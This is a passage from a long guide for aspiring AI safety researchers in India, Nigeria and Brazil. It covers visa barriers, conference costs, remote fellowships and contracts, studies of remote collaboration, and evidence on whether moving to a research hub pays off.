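Organizers choosing a European host country should consider which nationalities they expect. ThisDay reports that Belgium rejected 62% of Nigerian applications in 2024, the highest rate of any Schengen country, while Switzerland approved 79%. New India Abroad's *Belgium, Denmark post strongest Schengen visa approval rates for Indians* puts Belgium at the top for Indian applicants in 2025, along with Denmark and Germany, while Slovenia issued no visa in 46% of Indian cases. A workshop in Brussels could therefore suit guests from Bengaluru but not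 guests from Lagos. Travelers can't simply apply to a more lenient country, because they must apply to the one where they will spend most of the trip.

In 2025, NeurIPS tried adding a second site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego. This lets people present in person without an American visa, although Mexico requires visas from many Africans and Indians too. It also splits the attendees, so if most senior researchers go to San Diego, a student in Mexico City can hear talks and meet other students but misses many of the people who hire.

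Regional events require less travel. Deep Learning Indaba brings together African machine learning researchers, and Khipu does the same for researchers in South America. EAGx, a series of smaller conferences linked to EA Global, has held events in India, Nigeria and Mexico. These are good places to find local collaborators. Whether they lead to jobs in a hub depends largely on whether anyone from a hub comes, so organizers could spend part of their travel budget on bringing in two or three mentors from one. Mentors with American or British passports seldom have trouble getting a visa.

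### The cost of one attended conference

Suppose an organizer invites 30 African researchers to London for four days and Britain refuses visas to a third of them, close to the average for Africans in 2025. In round numbers for illustration, each application costs £200, including documents and travel to a visa center, a flight costs £700, and a room and meals cost £500. Without refusals, each guest would cost £1,400.

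| What the organizer pays for before the decision | Lost on each refusal | Total for 30 invitations | Cost per guest who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the application | £200 | £30,000 | £1,500 |
| The application and a non-refundable flight | £900 | £37,000 | £1,850 |
| Everything, with no refunds | £1,400 | £42,000 | £2,100 |

If *r* is the visa refusal rate, the cost per attending guest is the cost of a successful trip plus *r*/(1 − *r*) times the loss on each refusal. At a refusal rate of one third, the multiplier is 0.5, so half the loss from one refusal is added to the cost of each attending guest. At the US refusal rate for Kenyans, the multiplier is about 2.1, and each attending guest would cost about £4,400 with the same prices and everything paid in advance.

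Most of the avoidable loss comes from booking travel before the visa decision. An organizer who waits, or pays a little more for a refundable ticket, loses only £100 per attending guest to refusals. The calculation leaves out the applicants' time and averages refusals over a group. Someone paying for a single trip bears the whole loss if refused, and a second application may be no more likely to succeed than the first.

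### Three possible trips

Sandhya should apply for an American visitor visa while she still has her job. Seven years of steady work and a mother who depends on her are good evidence that she will return to India. If she resigned for a fellowship, she could no longer use her job as evidence. Consulates often give Indians visitor visas that last ten years, so one interview could cover several conferences.

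Tunde cannot visit the US for now. A conference in Kigali would be his safest choice, and a British one is worth trying if the host pays directly. Losing £200 would take roughly a tenth of his savings, while losing £1,400 would take most of them. His enrollment and teaching post in Lagos would help his visa application. If he got the visa and left Britain on time, he could cite that record when applying for a longer research visit.

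Lívia can go to the Prague summer school or a London conference without a visa. The US refuses visas to only 15% of Brazilian applicants, but a 23-year-old with no permanent job should expect a higher chance of refusal. She is still deciding whether policy work suits her, so she could start with a cheaper trip to an event in São Paulo or elsewhere in South America and save the flight to Europe for a course that pays for her room.

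## Working remotely for a team in a hub

A researcher who can't get a visa, or would rather not move, can work remotely for a team in Berkeley or London. The work can range from a few unpaid hours in the evenings to a permanent job.

| Arrangement | Usual commitment | Pay | Who handles tax and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentored project | 5 to 20 hours a week for about 3 months | Usually none | Nobody needs to |
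| Remote place in a fellowship | 20 to 40 hours a week for 2 to 3 months, sometimes longer | A stipend | The fellow |
| Research grant | Several months to a year | The budget the funder approves | The researcher |
| Contractor agreement | Anything from one task to full-time work | Invoices, by the hour or the task | The contractor |
| Employer of record | Usually a full-time job | A salary | The employer of record |

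### Part-time projects with a mentor

At SPAR, mentors post projects, applicants choose which ones to apply for, and each mentor picks a small team. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR* reports more than 2,000 applicants and more than 400 mentees per round, so roughly one applicant in five gets in. A single project can be much harder to get into, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular one in fall 2025 drew 249 applications. It recommends projects that have fewer applicants and match skills the applicant already has.

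Those 400 mentees share about 130 mentors, or about three mentees per mentor. According to SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, mentors give between two and ten hours a week. A mentor who gives five hours has about an hour and 40 minutes per mentee, including time to read drafts. SPAR looks for mentors with roughly the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student, so many of them can't hire anyone.

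Projects end with an online Demo Day, where mentees present to people from organizations such as Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. SPAR says most projects lead to a paper or preprint with mentees as co-authors. Of the more than 600 fellowship alumni in the count mentioned earlier, 13 had gone directly from SPAR to MATS or from MATS to SPAR, though they may have been strong candidates anyway.

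AI Safety Camp also runs online for about three months, but participants can propose their own research. A project lead writes a plan, improves it with an organizer, recruits a team and spends at least 10 hours a week on the project. Team members also give 10 hours a week and join weekly meetings, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, an events listing. Anyone at least a year into a doctorate can apply to lead, so Tunde could recruit people for his own study of safety training in Yoruba. Leads for the 2026 camp had to apply by late September, and team members by late November. If the 2027 camp follows the same calendar, he has missed both deadlines.

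He may not be paid. The organizers had hoped to offer $1,500 to each lead and $1,000 to each team member in 2026, but they had no money for stipends when they invited project proposals. If they could raise some, they planned to pay stipends only to people in low-income countries. The World Bank puts Nigeria and India one category above low-income, so applicants there may want to ask which definition the camp uses. For the following edition, AI Safety Camp budgeted up to $1,000 per project for software and computing.

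Apart Research, a nonprofit that works mostly online, runs weekend hackathons in which teams have 48 hours to write a short research report. It invites the most promising teams into a four-to-six-week "Studio" to turn the report into a proposal, and then into a four-to-six-month fellowship to turn the proposal into a paper. Apart's partners give each hackathon team $400 worth of free computing and each fellow more than $5,000 worth.

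By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart's hackathons. Apart had also supported 105 fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed papers between them, and it counted 30 placements at other organizations. It published these figures in an appeal for donations and did not estimate how many of the 30 would have found a job anyway. Still, a hackathon lets people find out in a weekend whether they enjoy research.

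Apart also runs part-time fellowships on particular subjects. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* describes one on checking that AI-written software does what its users intended, which would suit an engineer like Sandhya. Before joining any of these programs, she should check her employment contract, because many Indian technology companies restrict outside work.

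### Remote fellowships and research grants

Much of the scheduled support in an in-person fellowship works by video for fellows who take part remotely. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, messages in between, and usually a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps them plan and get past obstacles. Remote fellows can't use the free housing and weekday meals, so they may want to ask whether the program will pay them anything instead.

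Some programs are remote except for a short visit. In July 2026 CAISH, an AI safety group in Cambridge, paid to bring participants there for a week before eight to ten weeks of online research in teams of two to four. A week is easier to fit around a job than a three-month placement, but many participants would still need a visa.

A research grant gives more freedom but less support than working for a team. The applicant sends a funder a research plan and a budget for living costs, computing and perhaps a desk in a shared office. The funder rarely supervises the work, so the researcher has to find a mentor separately.

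Older advice on where to apply for funding may be out of date. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many independent AI safety researchers, is closing. EA Funds, which runs it, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will have a new full-time team and focus mainly on technical safety and governance.

Some funders prefer to pay a university or charity, which may keep part of the money for administration. Indian applicants should also check the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, which restricts donations from abroad. The Act generally doesn't cover ordinary payment for services, so a contract may be simpler than a grant.

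### Contractor agreements and employers of record

A contractor agreement sets out the work, the rate, the payment dates and who owns the results. The contractor then sends invoices. In 2025, Kairos advertised for a SPAR contractor whose contract could end in December or continue through the following May.

Contractors normally have to arrange their own health insurance and pension, and get no paid leave. Apart Research's *Hackathons Program Manager* advertises a full-time job, open to people anywhere in the world, at $25 to $45 an hour. Someone who worked 40 hours a week for 48 weeks would earn between $48,000 and $86,400. Even the lower figure is more than Sandhya earns now, but she might be worse off if she had to replace her employer's benefits herself.

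A court may decide that someone hired as a contractor is legally an employee if the organization sets their hours, supervises them daily and is their only client. The organization could then owe back taxes and benefits, which is one reason some small nonprofits refuse to hire abroad.

An employer of record avoids most of this problem. The research organization chooses the worker and directs the research. The employer of record signs a local employment contract, pays the salary in local currency, deducts tax and social insurance, and provides the benefits that local law requires. In Brazil these include a 13th month of salary each year and a bonus for paid vacation.

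The employer of record bills the organization for the salary, the benefits and a fee, often several hundred dollars a month. A fee of $600 a month would add 16% to a $45,000 salary but only 5% to a $150,000 one. The paperwork also takes time, so organizations mostly use this arrangement for jobs that will last a year or more.

A remote job may still involve travel. Kairos pays its head of SPAR $170,000 to $230,000, depending on experience and location, and allows remote work, but it expects several trips a year, mostly within the US. The travel ban would keep Tunde from making the US trips.

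### Tax, payments and working hours

People who work from home normally owe income tax where they live. MATS warns fellows that they may owe tax on their stipend under their own country's rules. American organizations usually ask foreign recipients for Form W-8BEN, which certifies that they are not US taxpayers. Brazilians generally have to pay tax on foreign income every month, so Lívia would need to set money aside from the first payment.

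The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and runs paid mentorships, warns that a stipend sent outside the US can take 30 business days, or about six weeks, to arrive. A small test payment before the work starts will show whether the bank details are correct and how much the banks deduct. Someone with as little money as Tunde should also ask for the first installment in advance.

Computing raises the same problem. Researchers can log in to rented machines from anywhere with a decent connection, but someone has to pay for the machines. Tunde could not put $8,000 a month on his own card and wait for MATS to reimburse him, since that is more than three times his savings. It is much better for the host to open the account and pay the cloud company directly.

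Working hours are harder to fix. This table shows the December overlap, in hours, between a 9-to-5 day in each home city and a 9-to-5 day elsewhere.

| Home | London | US East Coast | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lagos | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| São Paulo | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Tunde could work almost normal hours with a London team. Sandhya would find London easier than San Francisco, where an 8 a.m. call would be at 9:30 p.m. her time. One evening call a week is manageable, but if the San Francisco team makes its decisions in unplanned conversations through the day, she will wake up to find them already made.

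### Work that people cannot do from afar

AI companies limit which people, devices and networks can reach an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A company cannot recover them once a thief has a copy. Access from a home network in another country is harder to secure, and an outside collaborator may get none at all. These limits rule out much of the work on building safety measures into a company's next model.

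Many other projects need only public tools. Researchers can download an open-weight model and study its internal workings or retrain it on a rented machine. They can also pay to test commercial models over the internet. Tunde's research on Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin fits this description, as does most policy research.

Almost no one abroad can access classified material. People who handle it need security clearance and usually have to work in an approved room, so even a cleared employee in London cannot take it home. American export controls also sometimes require a license before a foreigner can see certain technical information, wherever that person is, including California.

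Some online services are closed to whole countries. Neuromatch, which runs online courses in computational science, has had to exclude applicants in Cuba, Syria and Crimea, and needed an exemption from American sanctions to enroll people in Iran. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models in India, Nigeria and Brazil but not in China, Russia or Iran. They may close the account of someone who uses software to disguise their location, perhaps halfway through an experiment.

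### The MATS extension of 2024

The best direct evidence on remote AI safety research comes from an extension that MATS ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, for people who had finished its ten-week program. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36. Unlike today's fellows, they had to find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

About 45% of them (16 people) worked from a shared office in London, 11% (4) from one in Berkeley, and 45% (16) remotely. The remote workers mostly cited visa problems or personal reasons. A few were already in the US but preferred not to be in Berkeley.

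Nobody dropped out, and about 75% of the fellows published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also gives a 57% rate for peer-reviewed papers, but describes it in one place as a share of all fellows and in another as a share of those who had published. If the second description is correct, about 43% of all fellows had a peer-reviewed paper.

Roughly five months after the extension, 18 people answered questions. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, which can be precarious. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so.

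Fellows liked the freedom of the extension, but some felt isolated. They asked for regular group discussions, more structured exchanges between colleagues, and help for remote fellows to meet people. In one case, fellows who were building on an earlier fellow's work lost several weeks because nobody had introduced them to that fellow. Alumni advised future fellows to find collaborators during the main program, prepare for their mentor to be less available, and visit London or Berkeley if they worked remotely.

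MATS did not compare the results of remote and in-person fellows. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end of the extension, and most of them had worked in London, so there is little information from remote fellows. The follow-up group was also so small that one more unemployed person would have raised the unemployment rate from 17% to 22%.

Splitting the results by location would not have been enough to show the effect of distance, because the London fellows also got weekly talks and a visit to Google DeepMind. Someone who works remotely because of a visa problem will also have fewer jobs to apply for afterwards, wherever they did the research. All the remote fellows had already completed the main program, so most knew their mentor and colleagues, and their experience is a poor guide to working remotely with people you have never met.

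None of MATS, SPAR or Apart appears to have published a proper comparison since. MATS could start by using its existing records to compare mentors' ratings of remote and in-person fellows who had similar application scores.

The closest evidence comes from a hackathon that Apart ran for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, with venues in 17 cities for people who wanted to work together. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an account by the organizer in Colombia, lists the results by city. Teams in the 17 cities submitted 129 of the 216 entries. About 8% of those 129 reached the top tenth and 23% reached the top fifth, so they did about as well as entries from elsewhere.

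Bogotá did much better, with 11 entries from its venue and 4 of the 13 prizes and honorable mentions. According to the organizer, it may have been the only venue with expert mentors available all weekend, which could matter more than having a room. But the entries for most other cities include some by people who worked at home, and a 48-hour contest is weak evidence about a year of research.

Apart is now trying an in-person format, for which it won support in 2026. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* describes a six-to-eight-week fellowship where the fellows work together and the mentors are remote. If Apart publishes the results in the same form as its online fellowship's, they would make a more useful comparison.

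### Distance and new ideas

Studies of other kinds of work have better numbers, but they cover different people. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analyzed 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the older work it was based on.

When all the authors were in one city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% when they were more than 600 kilometers apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. Different time zones seemed to reduce disruptive work further. Among teams spread over several cities, 24% of papers were disruptive if everyone shared a time zone and 22% if they did not.

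Most of this gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for the individual authors, their field, team size and several other factors. After adjustment, 20.4% of papers by local teams were disruptive, against 19.5% of those by remote teams. For patents, the adjusted figures were 58.2% and 56.5%. Papers by remote teams also received more citations on average.

The finding about how teams divide the work may be more useful to a newcomer. Lin and colleagues used the author contribution statements in about 90,000 papers to compare what the same scientists did when they worked with people in their own city and with people elsewhere.

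| The scientist helped to | Team in one city | Team in several cities |
|---|---|---|
| Conceive the research | 63% | 51% |
| Write the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analyze the data | 58% | 50% |
| Perform the experiments | 42% | 43% |

Distance mattered most between junior and senior people. In local teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, regardless of the gap in their citations. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for equally cited authors but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. That gap is extreme, but the same trend implies a chance of about 29% with a mentor who has 100 times as many citations.

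Another study of scientific papers suggests that the harm may have faded. In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) studied more than ten million research teams, comparing papers by teams that worked in one place with papers by the same teams after their members separated. On average, separation made the papers less disruptive, but the effect weakened in the 2010s and then became positive. Presidente suggests that better technology, including video calls, may be the reason.

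The two studies share an author and use similar measures, yet Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period. The results may differ because the studies covered different kinds of teams. Teams that separate have already worked together in person, whereas many of the remote teams in the larger comparison may never have done so. If that explains the difference, a researcher who has never met the team is more likely to face the penalty.

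Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav compared video calls with meeting in person in an experiment with 1,490 people at five sites of a telecommunications company in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, as Nature Asia reports. They paired people at random, either in the same room or by video, and asked each pair to invent new products and choose one to submit. The pairs in the same room had more ideas, and more creative ones. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 602 people, pairs in the same room averaged about 17 ideas and pairs on video about 15.

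Video did not make people worse at choosing between ideas, and according to Scientific American, the two groups' final ideas were equally good. *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation* (Horvát and Uzzi, 2022) reports Brucks and Levav's explanation for the effect on idea generation, that a screen limits how much information two people can share. In CORDIS's *Do virtual meetings kill creativity*, Brucks says the effect will probably not fade as people gain experience with video calls, because it also appeared among the company's staff. That seems at odds with the recovery Chen and colleagues found, but one brainstorming session is very different from a year of collaboration.

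People can also think of ideas alone. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that remote workers may have more ideas because they can control interruptions and concentrate on a hard problem for longer. Brucks and Levav's experiment doesn't contradict this, since everyone in it worked in pairs. A remote team could therefore write down ideas separately and use the call to choose between them.

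The best-known recent trial of working from home is more encouraging, but it tested hybrid rather than fully remote work. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, studied 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. For six months, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in every day. Of those who could work from home, 4.8% quit, compared with 7.2% of the others.

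Performance reviews and promotions were about the same in both groups over the next two years, and engineers in the two groups wrote similar amounts of code. Managers had expected the policy to reduce productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised it by 1%. However, everyone in the trial still spent at least three days a week with their colleagues, and they had worked at the company for 6.4 years on average.

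### What applies to someone the team has never met

None of these studies followed a junior researcher in Lagos or Bengaluru who joined a distant team without having met anyone on it. The Trip.com trial is the least relevant, because nobody in it was fully remote. Bloom and colleagues note that earlier studies of fully remote work often found lower productivity. Most of those studies covered call centers, data entry and help desks, where people work alone on routine tasks, so they are not much better guides to research. Bloom and colleagues also cite evidence that fully remote work can harm people's development and chances of promotion, which is a more serious worry for a beginner.

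Brucks and Levav's result probably applies to a first meeting between a mentee and a mentor, because they assigned partners at random and many pairs didn't know each other well. The loss was only a couple of ideas per session, though, and the mentee and mentor can make it up by preparing separately.

The division of work that Lin and colleagues found is probably the most important result for a newcomer. Remote researchers may do good experiments and co-author papers without learning how to choose a research question. This would hurt them later, since organizations short of senior staff want people who need little supervision. The small fall in disruptive papers matters much less to someone who has never published in the field.

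The value of working remotely also depends on the alternative. Researchers compare remote teams with teams in one place, but Tunde's alternative to a remote mentor is having no mentor in the field. Even a mentor with less than two hours a week for him could be a large improvement. Sandhya might get a job in London, so the disadvantages of distance give her more reason to hesitate.

### When a remote arrangement is failing

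There seems to be no research on when to give up on a remote arrangement, but the MATS fellows' complaints and the studies of distance suggest some early signs of trouble.

The easiest problem to notice is a mentor who keeps canceling. One missed call means little, but after two in a row the researcher should ask for a fixed weekly time and a second person who can answer questions in between. Sending a page of results the day before can also help, if it starts with the decision the mentor needs to make. If the mentor is too busy to read a page, the program should find another mentor well before the end of a three-month project.

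A remote researcher may receive a steady supply of tasks but never hear why the team chose them. This problem is easy to miss because the work may be going well and the mentor may be pleased with it. The researcher can ask to join the calls where the team plans its next project, or offer to write the first draft of a proposal. If the team can pay for only one trip, it should bring the researcher over when it is choosing a question, because analysis and editing are easier to do remotely.

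Isolation can also slow the research itself. A researcher who shows their work only to a mentor may spend weeks on a problem a colleague has already solved. A short talk to the wider team after the first month would let colleagues point out some of this duplication. Some people also need company during the day, which a local shared office can provide even if nobody there studies the same subject. Lívia's reading group could meet to work together one afternoon a week at no cost.

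Late calls that are tolerable for a few weeks become exhausting over a year. Sandhya could agree to be available two evenings a week and have the team write down its decisions on the others. If the work requires constant conversation, she should look for a team in a closer time zone.

Repeated late payments are a reason to stop work until the money arrives. People who borrow to cover rent or a cloud computing bill are taking a financial risk for an organization that is probably much richer than they are. They should tell the organization this at the first delay, while they can still afford to leave.

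## Deciding whether to move

A researcher who could get a visa still has to decide whether to move. The hubs have more employers and higher salaries, but rents are also higher, and moving means leaving family and contacts behind.

| What to compare | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Research output | Who would supervise the work, and how much computing comes with it |
| Income after rent | What is left each month after tax, rent and money sent home |
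| Chance of a lasting job | How many recent hires who needed a visa still work there |
| Legal security | How long the researcher could stay after losing the job |
| Family | Whether a partner could work, and who would look after parents |
| Influence at home | Which jobs and officials only a citizen or resident can reach |

The right to stay in a country can depend on keeping a job, which is easy to forget when the job is going well. Someone on an H-1B who loses their job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, whereas someone with a Global Talent visa in Britain can look for other work. An employer can quickly answer some questions about a move.

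The effect on research is much harder to measure, because we can't observe what the same person would have done had they chosen differently. Scientists who stay in the US publish more than those who leave, but they may have been better scientists to begin with. Grogger and Hanson's *Attracting Talent* found that foreign students with stronger academic ability were more likely to stay in the US after a doctorate. A useful study therefore has to compare people who stayed or left for reasons unrelated to ability.

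### Scientists who had to leave the United States

Some J-1 holders, including foreign students on Fulbright scholarships funded by the US government, must spend two years abroad after their exchange. Kahn and MacGarvie (2008) used this rule in *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* They traced 223 Fulbright scholars who had earned American doctorates in science or engineering, and paired each with a foreign student who was free to stay. Each pair came from the same university department, graduated at around the same time and, where possible, had the same doctoral adviser.

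The rule had a large effect on where people lived. The Fulbright scholars spent 78% of the following years outside the US, compared with 33% for the others. Kahn and MacGarvie estimated the effect of location from the differences that the rule created, instead of comparing people who left with people who stayed. They also used the income and continent of each person's home country to separate the effect of working in a rich country from that of working in a poor one. They adjusted for field, department ranking and the papers each person had published as a student.

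| Output, compared with working in the US | Country in the middle of the income range | Country richer than 90% of the range |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 57% fewer | 8% fewer, could be chance |
| Papers as first author | 62% fewer | No clear difference |
| Papers in leading journals | 80% fewer | 18% fewer, could be chance |

These figures come from a draft. The published version, *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016), also finds a large loss in poor countries and none in rich ones. India and Nigeria are both below the middle of the income range. Someone choosing between California and Germany has much less reason to worry about this loss.

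Even in rich countries, scientists outside the US were less likely to be a paper's last author, who in many sciences runs the laboratory and raises its money. The share of their papers with an American co-author was also about 26 percentage points lower than for those who stayed in the US. But they wrote as large a share of their papers with their former doctoral adviser. This is encouraging for someone considering a temporary move, since it suggests that a close working relationship can survive the return home.

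The design removes much, but not all, of the problem of differences in ability. Students choose whether to accept a scholarship that obliges them to leave, and according to a comment published with Kahn and MacGarvie's *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*, Fulbright scholars do not appear to be a random group. Before graduating, the scholars had published slightly less than the students they were compared with, although the difference could be due to chance. Kahn and MacGarvie therefore warn that they may have overstated the loss.

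Another reason to doubt the exact size of the gap is that it grew, from 41% to 57% for all papers in the middle-income country, after correcting for which scientists stayed. If the best scientists tended to stay, the correction should have made the gap smaller. Kahn and MacGarvie call this the most perplexing part of their results. It seems fairly safe to conclude that working in a poor country reduced these scientists' output, but less safe to say that it more than halved it.

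The loss was also largest for people who seemed likely, given their background, to stay in the US, so someone with good reasons to go home may lose less than average.

The sample represents some readers better than others. It included no Fulbright scholars from India or China. According to slides from a talk at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, a later version with 249 pairs had 120 Fulbright scholars from Latin America and 34 from the Middle East and Africa, but only seven from Asia. All of the scholars had already spent years in an American department, so the study is about whether to stay on, and Tunde can learn little from it about what a first trip would do for him. Many of them also needed laboratories, so an AI researcher who can rent computing power from anywhere may lose less by going home.

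### Mathematicians who moved

In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) studied people whose talent was visible before most of them had moved. They followed about 2,200 medalists who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, between 1981 and 2000. They recorded where the medalists worked in 2016 and compared migrants with people who had represented the same country and got the same score.

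| Where the medalist worked | Mathematics papers, weighted by citations | Chance of speaking at the field's main congress |
|---|---|---|
| Home country | 1 (the baseline) | 0.8% |
| United States | 5.2 times as many | 5.2 points higher |
| Britain | 2.8 times as many | 0.7 points higher, could be chance |
| Elsewhere | 3.2 times as many | 1.0 point higher, could be chance |

The ratios in the middle column follow from the study's regression results. Agarwal and colleagues describe the American figure as "four times more productive", counting only the increase over people who stayed.

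*Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the 2021 study, states in its summary that migrants to the US are up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries. The 2021 results don't support so large a gap, so a mathematician choosing between London and Berkeley should not expect to publish six times as much in Berkeley. On papers, migrants to the US did less than twice as well as migrants to Britain or elsewhere, and the British figure is imprecise. A roughly sixfold difference appears only between migrants to the US and people who stayed home, and only for congress speakers.

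This design does much less than the Fulbright one to rule out the possibility that more able people move more. An Olympiad score measures how well someone solved problems as a teenager, but not their ambition, their English or what happened at university. Success may also cause the move, if an American department notices a mathematician's brilliant work in their home country.

Agarwal and colleagues could also find current jobs for only 55% of the medalists, and assumed that the rest were still in their home countries. People who have left mathematics are probably harder to find online, so this assumption may have lowered the average for those who stayed. However, the 2023 version finds that the difference came mainly from academics producing more in the US than at home, rather than from people who stayed home taking jobs outside universities.

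According to a 2021 IMF article, International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from low-income countries go on to publish, on average, 34% fewer mathematics papers than equally talented contestants from high-income countries, and receive 56% fewer citations.

Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed 610 former contestants in 2019. Two-thirds of those from developing countries said the US was their first choice for an undergraduate degree, and a quarter studied there. Given a choice between an unfunded place at a leading university and a funded one at a lower-ranked university, 81% chose the funded place. Most people in that position can't realistically accept an offer in a hub unless it covers their rent.

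### Programmers who won a visa lottery

The best evidence on pay comes from people much like Sandhya. In *The Effect of International Migration on Productivity*, Clemens (2012) studied 14,799 workers whom a large Indian software company entered in the 2007 and 2008 H-1B visa lotteries. Winners and losers worked on the same projects and, on average, differed only in whether they had a visa.

In June 2009, working abroad raised a programmer's annual pay by between $55,000 and $58,000. That was about six times the Indian salary at market exchange rates, but only 2 to 2.5 times after adjusting for local prices. Because workers got visas by chance, differences in ability cannot explain the gap. The main weakness is that about 14% of the workers had left the company by then, and Clemens could not see where they went or what they earned.

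Very little of the increase lasted after people came home. Winners who were in India in 2009 earned only 2 to 3% more than losers who were there. Some of those winners had not gone abroad yet, but even after allowing for them, Clemens puts the lasting gain at no more than about 6%. The published version, *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens 2013), concludes that skills and technology explain much less than half of the pay gap between the countries, and that location itself may have a large effect.

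If the same is true in AI safety, a few months in Berkeley will not raise an engineer's salary in Bengaluru much. The lasting benefit of a fellowship would have to come from a mentor's recommendation, a paper or a better sense of which problems matter, and pay at a software company is a poor measure of any of these.

### What AI researchers said they wanted, and what they did

In *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked AI researchers where they might move and why. They contacted 3,030 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered. They ran the survey in September and October 2019, before the pandemic and the recent changes to American visas, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

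Among respondents living outside the US, 58% put their chance of moving there within three years above 25%. The figure was 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada and 10% for China. When asked what mattered in choosing a country, 91% picked professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate and 60% personal relationships. Just under half picked the ease of immigrating. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a fuller report on the survey, adds that only 36% of those living in Asia picked personal relationships, compared with about 64% in Europe and the US.

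Most respondents lived in North America or Western Europe and already had a paper at a top conference, so the results are a weak guide to what a newcomer in Lagos or São Paulo wants. Family may also matter more when people actually leave than when they imagine moving. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed people with AI doctorates from American universities. Of those who had left the United States, 57% cited family and friends, almost as many as cited jobs.

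There appears to be no newer survey of AI researchers that asks the same questions. The closest recent evidence is on where researchers actually worked. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at NeurIPS that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer Chinese researchers are coming to the United States.

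Surveys of American science in general are gloomier. The AAU, an association of research universities, cites a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, where more than 75% of about 1,600 researchers said they were considering leaving the US, though many of them may not go. The think tank ITIF (2026) summarizes a 2026 survey of 1,000 researchers with federal health funding, 13% of whom said their laboratories had lost people to other countries. Neither survey was about AI, where salaries are much higher.

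### Arguments about living in a hub

People in AI safety and the effective altruism (EA) movement have argued for years about whether to move, mostly in forum posts. The posts draw on their writers' own lives, so they are better evidence of what someone might gain or lose than of how often that happens.

The usual case for moving is that people learn faster and find work more easily when colleagues are nearby. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples. Its author and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, had each worked at four organizations in the Bay Area, which they could do only because so many were close together. Habryka also thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched LessWrong without knowing one of his collaborators socially.

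Not everyone who lives in a hub gets these benefits. According to *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, many of the writer's friends in hubs work from home most days, go to two or fewer events a month and barely talk to anyone in shared offices. The post also suggests that groupthink is more common in the biggest hubs. These are one person's impressions, but they give anyone planning a move a reason to ask how many days a week the team actually spends together.

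Founders may gain the most from moving to a hub. *Say nay to the Bay as the default* favors starting projects on the US East Coast, but a commenter replied that new organizations there would give up being near other organizations and especially near funders. Salaried engineers have less need to meet funders.

One argument for staying is that skilled people are scarcer outside the main hubs. *Impact-oriented Migration* argues that skilled people who take jobs in Lusaka, Zambia, almost always fill a role that would otherwise stay empty, get more responsibility than they would in the US, and train others. Much of this should also apply to someone who never left. The first interpretability researcher in a country probably adds more than the tenth on a team in Berkeley, provided the first can do the work.

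That condition is serious because a role has to exist before anyone can fill it, and in most cities nobody is offering to pay for AI safety research. Tunde would be one of very few people in Lagos working on the subject, but he would also have nobody to tell him that an experiment was badly designed. The results for scientists in poor countries suggest that this kind of disadvantage can outweigh the benefits of scarcity, at least for research. Scarcity is probably a better argument for teaching, organizing and policy work, which depend more on knowing local people.

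Access to government is the clearest advantage of staying. Most governments prefer or require citizens for policy jobs, so Lívia could apply for posts in Brasília that no British researcher could get. She also speaks Portuguese and knows people who will work in the ministries. Brazil does not build the most advanced models and has less power over the companies that do, but it makes its own rules for AI and votes in international bodies. Few people there specialize in the risks that concern AI safety researchers. Someone who plans to work in Brazilian policy could still benefit from a year in London, as long as she keeps up her contacts at home.

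How hard it is to move depends a good deal on age. *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home*, by someone who returned to Australia for a job, advises people to choose deliberately where they live instead of letting the years pass. Going home is much easier at 28 and single than at 42 with a spouse and two children. The post also argues that people can get many of the benefits of a hub by living there for a limited time.

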